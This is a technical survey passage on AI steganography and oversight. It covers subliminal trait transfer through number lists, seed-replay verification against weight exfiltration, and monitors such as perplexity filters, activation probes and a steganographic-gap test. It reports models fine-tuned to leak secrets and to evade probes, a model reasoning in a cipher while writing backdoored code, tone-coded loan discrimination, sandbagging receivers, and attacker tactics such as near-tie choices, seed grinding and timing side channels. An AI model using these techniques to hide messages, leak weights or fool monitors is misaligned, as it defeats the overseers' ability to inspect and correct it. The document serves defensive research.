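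They then had the dolphin teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, such as a claim that they are "vicious bullies". The student still named dolphins 18 points more often than the control. Nearly all of the meaning was negative about dolphins, so the wording must have passed on the preference.

This complicates the use of paraphrasers to remove hidden messages. A paraphraser replaces one model's free choices with its own, so if a company trains a new model on the result, that model could pick up the paraphraser's traits. These experiments did not test the more hopeful case, in which a neutral model rewords a biased teacher's answers. Paraphrasing could not clean lists of random numbers, because they have no meaning to preserve.

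### How this differs from a message

The prisoners choose a payload, agree on a code and decode each other's letters. Subliminal learning happens without anyone choosing a payload or decoding a message. The instruction about owls only makes some numbers slightly more likely in the teacher's output. Training the student on those numbers makes it more likely to produce them, and the same changes to its weights happen to make it more likely to produce "owl" too.

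A student can also pick up the topic of a teacher's trait but mostly not the attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did pass on with the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher had been told to love it and 3% when it had been told to hate it.

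A single list contains very little evidence of the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each list by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the biased instruction and its probability under neutral ones. The average score over the biased teacher's lists equals the relative entropy between the two distributions, so it is positive whenever the instruction affects the lists at all, though individual lists often have negative scores.

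A list's score only weakly predicted how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase comes from averaging over each group, but the increase is also consistent with a weak push that accumulates while the noise partly cancels.

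More data produces a stronger and more specific effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on off-topic data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

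Dong and colleagues also tested 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained the most in only two cases, and a tiger teacher could produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal gained the most in 14 cases. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones. The student's behaviour revealed at most 4 bits after 40,000 examples, or about 0.0001 bits per example. Any of the deliberate codes would send a message far faster.

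### Replications and disputes

Other researchers have reproduced subliminal learning many times, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher had been told to love. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that number lists raised the probability of the target animal by an average of only 3 percentage points across five open models.

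Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by a number called its rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

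Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model while training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Transfer therefore doesn't require leaving some weights untrained or using such an optimizer, though both may matter in larger, instruction-tuned models.

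Tang and colleagues also challenged the need for a shared starting point. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students in this group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
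| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is much larger when the models share a starting point, but some of it remains when they don't. Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) report using normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Stalin from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still had associations with its subject after filtering, so its meaning may explain part of the transfer.

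More complex traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while a control student with similar training stayed at 27%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names. This student, however, learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which hold much more information than the written numbers.

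### Filtering data by content

A filter for mentions of owls will find nothing in a list of numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda teacher's lists from control lists, and it reached an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. If that small excess is real and the scores follow a bell curve, averaging them over 1,000 lists from one source would raise the AUC to about 0.99. But the classifier needs examples from a teacher known to have the trait, and someone screening data usually doesn't know which trait to look for.

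Finding divergence tokens has a similar drawback, because it requires other versions of the teacher with different traits. Weckbecker and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating how much each example or token contributed to the student's preference. Their best method worked well for some combinations of model and animal but failed for others.

Knowing where the data came from may therefore be more useful than reading it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. A company could also choose a teacher from a different model family, which should weaken the effect. Dong and colleagues warn that a trial on a small sample can miss a trait that appears at full scale.

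Changing the training itself can also help. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized students for moving away from the original model early in training. In the mathematics experiments, this reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The same method barely worked in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, where it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

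It may also be possible to identify a trait after training. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into the words those changes made more likely. They could then name the trait of nearly every student without seeing the training data, including traits such as colours, which had almost no effect on the images that an image generator produced using the student.

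## Replaying generation to limit what served text can carry

An attacker who takes over the software that runs a language model can pick its tokens directly and use the free choices in ordinary replies to send out secrets. The most valuable secret on the server may be the model's weights, which can take up a terabyte. Paraphrasing every reply would disrupt these messages but would also change the text customers receive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that leaves the text unchanged. The company records the seed for each reply, and a trusted machine later works out which tokens that seed should have produced.

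Replaying generation from a recorded seed exposes programs that replace the random draws with message bits. If the seed for a patch review leads to "Broadly" and the server writes "Overall" to signal 00, the replay shows a mismatch, even though both words are equally likely. If computers repeated their calculations exactly, a compromised server could hide nothing this way. In practice, honest runs differ slightly, and the server can hide information only within those differences.

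### How a seed picks a token

Many systems draw tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. They add a separate random number to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, and their distribution ensures that each token is picked with its assigned probability.

In the patch review, "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "reject" 0.1, so the score of "approve" is about 2.2 higher. "Reject" wins only if its random number is more than 2.2 higher than that of "approve", which happens in a tenth of draws. Suppose the seed gives "reject" a random number that is 2.18 higher. "Approve" then wins by only about 0.02, and an error in the scores slightly larger than that could change the verdict.

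### Why honest runs differ

Such errors arise because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies batching as the main reason that the order of additions changes. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the order in which its software adds some numbers depends on the size of the batch. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a customer cannot control how many other people are using the server. *Vosti* (2026) lists other choices that can change the result, including how the server splits long prompts, when it reuses stored calculations, and whether a smaller model drafts tokens for the main one to check (speculative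 decoding).

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which involves no random draws. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

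These differences occur even with a fixed seed. Rinberg and colleagues collected 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, all with the same seed, and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever two replies diverge. The tree branched at about 5% of its points. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2%, so conditions on the commercial servers probably caused much of the variation.

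### Checking the finished text

The trusted machine, or verifier, runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply to get the model's scores at every position, based on the tokens the customer received. It adds the random numbers from the recorded seed to these scores and finds the token that should have won at each position. If the verifier generated the reply again and compared the two texts, one innocent mismatch would leave the model continuing a different text, and nearly everything after it could differ. Because the verifier handles all the positions in parallel, it can typically process 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as a server generating text.

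If the server sent a different token from the one the replay produced, the verifier estimates how likely it is that numerical noise alone would have made that token win. Suppose the noise in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure). A token that trails the winner by 0.02 would win in about 39% of honest runs, while one that trails by 0.5 would win in fewer than one in a trillion. The verifier flags a token when this estimate falls below a threshold.

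The tokens above the threshold form the accepted set for that position. A server can avoid detection only by choosing from this set, so if the set has A tokens, the choice can carry at most log₂ A bits, which is zero when there is only one token. The sum of these logarithms over the whole reply is an upper bound on the leak, whatever encoding the attacker uses and even if the receiver knows the seed. This is the entropy bound applied to the few choices that the seed leaves open.

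The likelihood estimate is imperfect, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B it gave about 0.1% of honestly drawn tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check how highly the model ranked an unlikely token before the random numbers were added. If the token was among the model's top eight choices, they call it suspicious and count it as a leak of up to 3 bits. If it ranked lower, they call it dangerous and count it as about 16 bits, as though the server could have sent any token in the vocabulary.

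In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the same replay to check whether a company is running the model it advertises, and they compare it with two other kinds of check. The first keeps a record of the model's internal calculations. This shows that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote the text, because a dishonest company could write anything and then use the model to compute the matching record. The second measures how surprising the tokens are on average. They defeated this check by running a degraded model and adjusting its temperature until the average looked normal, but the seeded replay still detected the change.

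### From 2% of positions to 0.02 bits

Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched the replay exactly, and that there were usually only two or three alternatives at the other positions. For a rough calculation, Rinberg and colleagues assume that 2% of positions accept two tokens and the rest accept one. Each open position can carry 1 bit, so the average is

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

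At this rate a 128-bit key would take about 6,400 tokens.

A server could try to beat the average by generating many replies and sending one with an unusual number of near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues prove that this gains little under certain conditions. The random numbers for each token must depend on the tokens before it, so the server has to work through each possible reply to find its near-ties. The server must also have time for only a limited number of attempts, the seed must be longer than the reply, and the receiver must not know the seed. The limit per token is then

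(p + δ) log₂ q

where p is the share of open positions, q is the number of tokens accepted at each, and δ is a small allowance for luck. The chance of finding a reply that exceeds this limit falls exponentially with the length of the reply.

The paper presents another theorem as a stronger bound, for a server that has to commit to each token before a trusted machine releases the random numbers for the next. But at the same values of p and q, its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the earlier figure of 0.02. The formula seems to assume that a forced position always flips the intended bit, which a receiver could undo by flipping it back. The 0.02-bit figure is the more useful estimate, but it assumes that open positions occur independently. The researchers warn that an attacker might find prompts for which open positions are more common or occur together.

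### Measurements on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, replied to each prompt with up to 500 tokens. No server tried to leak anything. The researchers measured how many tokens the verifier would have accepted and calculated the most information an attacker could have sent.

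For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reportedly reduces "exfiltratable information" to less than 0.5%, which would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take an estimated more than 200 days instead of about one.

The 0.5% is a share of the roughly 16 bits that a token could carry if the server could send any token in the vocabulary, so it corresponds to about 0.08 bits per token. A server that used all of that freedom would send gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. An attacker who kept the text normal would already be limited to the text's entropy. List decoding achieved 0.67 to 1.60 bits per token, so a limit of 0.08 bits would slow such an attacker by a factor of about 8 to 20. This is still a large reduction for a check that does not alter the text. The 0.08 bits are an upper limit, and a real code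 would probably carry less.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts express the rate as a percentage, so the lower figure may be the intended one. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the verifier labels dangerous. At 1%, a 500-token reply would contain about five false alarms on average, while at 0.01% only one reply in 20 would contain any. Neither figure includes the tokens labeled suspicious, which could make up nearly another 0.5%.

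Longer prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly. However, Kezins (2026) found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that prompts chosen to raise a model's entropy roughly halve the protection.

### Adding up evidence over many replies

A company still has to decide when mismatches justify an alarm. If every very unlikely token triggers the alarm, honest traffic will eventually set it off, while a patient attacker who uses only near-ties may never trigger it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) instead combines weak evidence from many replies.

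Recording only whether a reply contains a mismatch would be of little use, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained one, depending on the model. The researchers' monitor therefore also measures the margin by which the correct token should have won. Numerical noise often reverses a margin close to zero but rarely reverses a wide one. For each of seven minimum margins, the monitor records whether the reply contains a mismatch at least that wide. The researchers first estimate a cautious upper limit, q, on how often honest replies contain such a mismatch.

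For each minimum margin, the evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The monitor sets λ from earlier replies only, and makes it larger if they contained more mismatches than expected.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without halves it. If one in ten honest replies contains a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the rate to six in ten, ten replies with six mismatches multiply the evidence by about 1,700.

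The monitor averages the evidence over the seven margins and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is never expected to rise has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. A bad estimate of the honest rates could add up to 0.5%, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software remain similar to those used to set the limits.

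Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models, drawing 1,000 random sequences of 250 replies for each model and setting. The first attacker did not know the seed and hid an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token by choosing among tokens with nearly the highest score. The monitor caught this attacker in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and never raised an alarm on honest replies.

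The second attacker knew the seed. At each near-tie it could send either the correct token or the runner-up, and everywhere else it sent the correct token. The table shows how many bits per token it hid, followed by how often the monitor caught it within 250 replies. Each column uses a different limit on the difference in likelihood score that counts as a near-tie.

| Model | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.05 | Up to 0.1 |
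|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 (0%) | 0.018 (46%) | 0.036 (100%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 (6%) | 0.026 (100%) | 0.047 (100%) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 (0%) | 0.024 (0%) | 0.046 (2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 (0%) | 0.017 (0%) | 0.030 (0%) |

The last two models have more honest mismatches, including at wide margins, so an attacker can hide more among them. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A small numerical error might change which part the model uses and so lead to a larger error, but four models are too few to establish this as the cause.

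At 0.030 bits per token, the attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B could send about 2,100 bits in 250 replies without being caught, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. Sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 260 trillion tokens. The check therefore protects a model's weights much better than it protects a password.

The researchers also tried an alarm that went off at the first token classified as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rule. It went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences but never caught the attacker who did not know the seed. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, while that attacker used only highly ranked ones, which the rule classifies as suspicious at worst. This was a harsh way to apply the rule, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine results across tokens.

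All the sequences for a given setting came from the same 250 replies, so they are not independent tests. The models also handled one request at a time, and a busy server with changing batches might produce more mismatches even without an attack. Both attacks assume the receiver can see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some commercial services do not provide. Without them, an attacker could still use a slower code that needs only the text.

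### Removing the honest variation

Making the server's calculations repeatable would leave an attacker fewer near-ties to exploit. Doing so used to slow servers down considerably. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with repeatable calculations and 26 without. *CoRun* (2026) reports that one basic operation, matrix multiplication, could be up to 36 times slower. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable results could force its whole batch onto slower software and cut the server's output by 56%.

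In November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues reported in *Detent* that they had produced repeatable results with only 4% to 17% more time per token than standard software, compared with 67% to 930% more for existing methods. They also got a separate training program to reproduce every token probability exactly. A verifier that matched the server this closely could accept just one token at each position, which would reduce the limit on the leak to zero.

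However, such a verifier would need to do the same calculations as the server, down to the order of the additions. Rinberg and colleagues wanted the verifier to run on separate, simpler software that would be easier to protect. Companies also use several kinds of processor, and Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still have to tolerate some numerical differences. When they allowed for two kinds of processor running Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard measure could no longer reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which took only a few thousand tokens to detect on matching hardware.

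Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could also recognize near-ties and settle them by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first alphabetically. Speculative decoding, which neither they nor Karvonen and colleagues tested, complicates replay because the verifier may need a record of how the server chose each token. Some versions also accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more choices.

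### What the check depends on

The attacker must have no access to the verifier or to the logs of every prompt, reply and seed. The verifier will never check a reply that the server sends without logging. The verifier can save work by checking a random sample, but only if the attacker cannot predict which replies it will pick. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

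The server must not be able to choose the seed either. If it could, it could signal "Broadly" in a patch review by trying seeds until the model wrote that opening, which would take four attempts on average. It would then record the successful seed, and every token would match the replay. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so limiting retries helps, but a trusted machine still has to supply the seeds.

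The proofs also assume that the attacker has no side channels, which are ways to send information outside the text. For example, a server could encode bits in short delays between tokens, and replaying the tokens would not reveal those bits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would remove signals in the timing and the electrical or optical properties of the transmission, and in the headers that computers attach to data. Taps on the cables would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check it.

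Even if all these conditions hold, replay cannot detect a message that comes from the model itself, a case Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude. If training has taught a model to hide information in its wording, the verifier runs the same weights and gets the same tokens. The model that researchers trained in 2026 to hide secrets from its system prompt in its output would pass the check. The lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls would also pass, because the teacher generated them.

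## What a monitor can detect, and from which signals

Regenerating a reply from its seed cannot reveal a message that the model itself hid in it. To find one, a monitor has to look for signs of a code in the text, examine the model's internal computations, or compare what different readers can do with the text.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest check uses perplexity to measure how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits. It resembles the branching factor, but it depends on the tokens in one particular text. A perplexity filter flags texts with unusually high or low perplexity.

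An ordinary eight-token patch review has about 3.5 bits of surprise, or a perplexity of about 1.4. If a sender hides 9 bits by choosing uniformly among all 512 acceptable reviews, half of the nearly forced tokens become rare alternatives, and each of these adds about 10 bits of surprise. This raises the average review to about 30 bits, or a perplexity of about 13, which a perplexity filter would easily catch. But a sender who hides 3 bits in the opening and the synonym, using each option at its usual rate, leaves the perplexity at 1.4.

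Dimgba and Williams used a detector to decide which responses to rewrite. It relied mostly on measurements of this kind, taken with two small models. It also had a separate scanner for invisible formatting characters, which can hide a message without changing any visible word. The table shows how well the detector separated responses containing each kind of hidden message from clean responses, and how many responses it flagged at the strict setting.

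| Hiding place | AUC | Flagged at the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Token choices, one bit in each | 0.99 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms, one to four bits per response | 0.73 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 |
| No message | – | 1 of 104 |

The AUC for all three kinds together was 0.90, which does not show that the strict detector missed nearly every synonym message. The high score for token choices is also weak evidence about detecting better encoders, because this code put a whole bit into every token, however predictable the token was, and so disturbed the model's usual frequencies.

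An encoder that preserves those frequencies leaves almost nothing for a filter to measure. *STEALTH* (2026) describes one and calculates that its rounding errors would add less than 0.002 to a warden's advantage, even after a million 300-token messages.

### Model judges and odd text

Researchers also ask language models to judge whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, argues that these models can miss a hidden message, because the text containing it can look entirely normal, as the prisoners' reviews do. The models can also flag harmless text, because odd text can be a by-product of training or of faulty hosting software, as with R1's gibberish.

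A judge needs to know roughly what normal text looks like, and this is hard to establish for chains of thought. Collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent. A sample from one model also may not help with another, because normal reasoning varies widely between models.

A monitor can be much more reliable when it has access to more than the text. For example, only a classifier with the model's token scores could reliably detect the encoder that researchers trained in 2026.

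### Probes of internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as one bit of a secret. If a simple probe predicts the secret much better from a suspect model's activations than from the original model's, the suspect model may be preparing to send the secret.

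Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's outputs, so a change in perplexity or word frequencies is weak evidence of a leak. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) tested this in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, using models they fine-tuned to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt in their replies. In most of the models, these statistics and the quality of the text stayed within the normal range for heavy fine-tuning. The exception was a version of Ministral-8B with all its weights fine-tuned, whose text became noticeably less coherent.

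They also calculated that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a relative entropy of only 0.038 bits per token. This is too optimistic for the sender because it assumes that the model already gives a probability of 0.3 to whichever token the message requires. Hiding 10 bits means choosing among 1,024 alternatives, whose probabilities average less than 0.001. With a probability of 0.001, the same formula gives about 1.5 bits, roughly 40 times as much.

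To test detection, Westphal and colleagues put 1,000 made-up secrets into prompts unlike those used in training, and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Final-layer probes for individual bits were correct 95% to 100% of the time in most of the fine-tuned models and about 60% of the time in the original models.

Those probes require knowledge of the code, but a second kind needs only the list of made-up secrets. It uses the model's activations to predict a set of numbers that represents the secret. Its score is the similarity between the predicted and true numbers, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers tested it on models whose messages they had scrambled so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. In Llama, the score rose from 0.35 in the original model to 0.46 after training with LoRA and 0.52 after training all the weights. In Ministral,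 it rose from 0.26 to 0.50 with LoRA but was only 0.24 after training all the weights. The activations therefore revealed information about the secret in three of the four trained models.

### Fewer options in the prompt

The follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), covered five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen3 and one model each from the Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used a linear probe and a small neural network. A probe flagged a model only if its score exceeded a threshold at every layer examined, and the researchers set the thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on the original model.

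The linear probe flagged every model except the larger Qwen3, and the neural network probe flagged every model except Llama, so together they caught all five. After the models were trained further to evade the linear probe, neither probe flagged any of them, and they still sent the complete secret in 58% to 79% of their replies.

The researchers then replaced their widely varied test prompts with ones that all followed a template such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" Both kinds of probe now flagged all five models, though the models still sent the complete secret in 52% to 77% of replies.

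Their explanation is that the evasive models mixed the secret with optional features of the prompt's wording. Suppose the secret is one bit, a prompt can use either of two phrasings, and the activations record only whether the bit matches the phrasing. If the phrasing varies at random, a probe that cannot take it into account does no better than chance at recovering the secret. If every prompt uses the same phrasing, the record reveals the secret.

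More generally, let H be the entropy of the secret once the content of the reply is fixed, and let η be the entropy left in the optional features. If the receiver can recover the secret perfectly, the activations that represent the content must contain at least H − η bits of information about it. The secrets in this experiment had about 26 bits of entropy, so if the optional features had only 10 bits, those activations would have to contain at least 16. This bound does not guarantee that a simple probe can extract the information, but the experiment provides evidence that probes can.

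Holding too much of the prompt fixed can make the test useless. When the researchers varied only the secret in the prompt, even the original models' activations revealed a lot about it, because any model has to process its prompt. Comparison with the original model is therefore essential, but a 5% false-positive rate on that model doesn't measure how often the probes would flag a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose.

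The test also requires the model's weights and a good guess about what kind of secret the model might leak. A company has the weights of its own models, but usually not those of agents that other companies run. Probes could become more important if models begin to reason in their internal states instead of in text. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether this will happen.

### Comparing two readers

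A hidden message is useful only if its receiver acts on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare how much a text helps the receiver, which may have a code for reading it, with how much it helps a trusted reader of similar ability that does not have the code. For a chain of thought, the receiver is the model that wrote it.

They first define usable information. Choose a task and a way to score it, such as the percentage of correct answers. Let U(X) be the best score that a class of readers can achieve from the question X alone, and U(X, Z) the best score when they also have the text Z. The usable information in Z is

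I = U(X, Z) − U(X)

Usable information depends on the reader's abilities, unlike the mutual information in the entropy bound. Encrypting a text may preserve all its information but make none of it usable without the key. Processing a text can increase its usable information, though it can never increase mutual information, so a paraphraser can turn a coded chain of thought into one that a monitor can use.

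The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' usable information:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(trusted reader)

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the normalized gap, the share of the receiver's benefit that the trusted reader does not get.

Suppose a patch review secretly encodes, in three bits, which of eight files has a flaw, and the task is to name the file. Without the review, the receiver and the trusted reader are each right 12.5% of the time. With it, the receiver is always right, a gain of 87.5 percentage points. A trusted reader who doesn't know how the message is encoded gains nothing, so the gap is 87.5 points and the normalized gap is 1. If the trusted reader has decoded one of the three bits, four files remain possible and the reader is right 25% of the time, a gain of 12.5 points. The gap falls to 75 points and the normalized gap to 0.86.

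No test of the text alone can detect a perfectly secure scheme, but this comparison can because it also uses the receiver's answers. The auditor must be able to show both readers the same text and score what they do without letting them cause harm. This is usually possible with a chain of thought, since a company can replay it to any model.

### What the gap showed in experiments

In their simplest test, Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B reason about mathematics problems, exam questions and coin flips. They gave the original reasoning to one copy of the model and a partly enciphered version to another. The normalized gap rose smoothly from 0, when they enciphered none of the words, to 1, when they enciphered all of them.

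They also trained models to track coin flips in code words. One model used two words, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another used four, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Code words in the reasoning | Code words the trusted reader knew | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | none | 0.92 |
| Four | two | 0.29 |
| Four | all four | about 0 |
| Two | none | 0.70 |

In two of these cases, the trusted reader lacked two words, yet the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70, so the number of unknown words is a poor measure of how well a code hides something. A reader who knows "Sun" and "Moon" can perhaps infer the other words from context. Giving the trusted reader more time to think also reduced the gap for the two-word code, and the reader worked out the code more often in its written reasoning.

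A third test was closer to sabotage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. Both readers had to find that input in the reasoning. The gap grew as training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000.

### Choosing the reader and the task

The trusted reader has to be about as capable as the receiver. If it is weaker, it may miss information that any competent reader could find, and the gap between the two will suggest a code where there is none. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the text is only a noisy measurement of a coin toss. A competent reader guesses the coin correctly 69% of the time and one that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points even though nothing is hidden.

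A weak reader can also make the gap too small. In the enciphering test, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B sometimes produced a negative gap because it had more to gain from reading the reasoning. The newest model is not always the best choice either. In the backdoor test, GPT-4.1 readers had smaller gaps than GPT-5 readers. GPT-4.1 may have found the cipher easier because it came from the same family as the writer, or stricter safety training may have hindered GPT-5.

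The choice of task matters as much. Anwar and colleagues used the cipher from the first test, which changed letters but left digits alone, to encipher solutions to mathematics problems. Some solutions also contained a remark that the model was being tested. The gap was large when the task was to spot the remark, but it stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, because both readers could follow the numbers.

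A model can discriminate even when the gap is zero or negative. In another loan experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and favourable ones for Welsh applicants, and then to decide from the tone. An untrained copy could read the tone equally well, and both made the "correct" decision about 88% of the time. The untrained copy had started with a lower score, so it gained 22 points while the trained model gained 11, and the normalized gap was −1. By this definition the summaries hid nothing, but the loan decisions still depended on nationality.

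Anwar and colleagues also proved that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces a gap of zero on every task. In the patch review, an auditor who tests for the flawed file would miss a coded meeting time. A message can also be meaningless until the receiver learns something else, such as a number that appears only after deployment. The auditor can narrow what a sender can hide by adding tasks, but has to think of each one.

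A receiver that recognizes the test could deliberately do badly, which would shrink the gap between its performance and the trusted reader's. The gap also shrinks if the prompt doesn't bring out everything the receiver can do. If the prompt instead leaves the trusted reader performing below its ability, the gap widens and creates false alarms.

### From detection to protection

A detector only helps if somebody acts on its alarms. Similarly, a better rewriter would have done little against Dimgba and Williams's synonym messages, because the strict detector let nearly all of them through unchanged.

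A more sensitive detector also sends more clean responses to be rewritten. In one test, the system rewrote 16 of 48 clean responses. The average similarity between the original and rewritten versions of those 16 was 0.960, and the lowest was 0.924. The average across all 48 was 0.987 because it included the 32 responses that were left unchanged. A rewrite can also score high even if it loses or changes a figure or condition.

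False alarms also outnumber correct ones when hidden messages are rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 hides a message in its token choices. Among a million responses, the strict detector would flag about 49 of the 100 with messages and about 9,600 of the others, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm among 104 responses, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%.

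### Pooling weak evidence

A monitor can detect hidden information better by combining many outputs from the same source. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes an older version of this problem, in which a sender spreads a message over part of a large set of images and an analyst pools the evidence from the whole set.

If the synonym detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the responses are independent, its AUC of 0.73 implies that averaging its scores over 20 responses with hidden messages would catch about 93% of senders at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This estimate may be optimistic, since the same assumptions predict that the detector would catch about 7 of 104 single responses, and it caught one.

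A sender can respond by hiding messages in only one response out of ten. The average shift in the score is then a tenth as large, so the monitor needs about 2,000 responses for the same result. The sender gets 200 messages through instead of 20 but has to write 100 times as many responses, which is another example of the square-root law.

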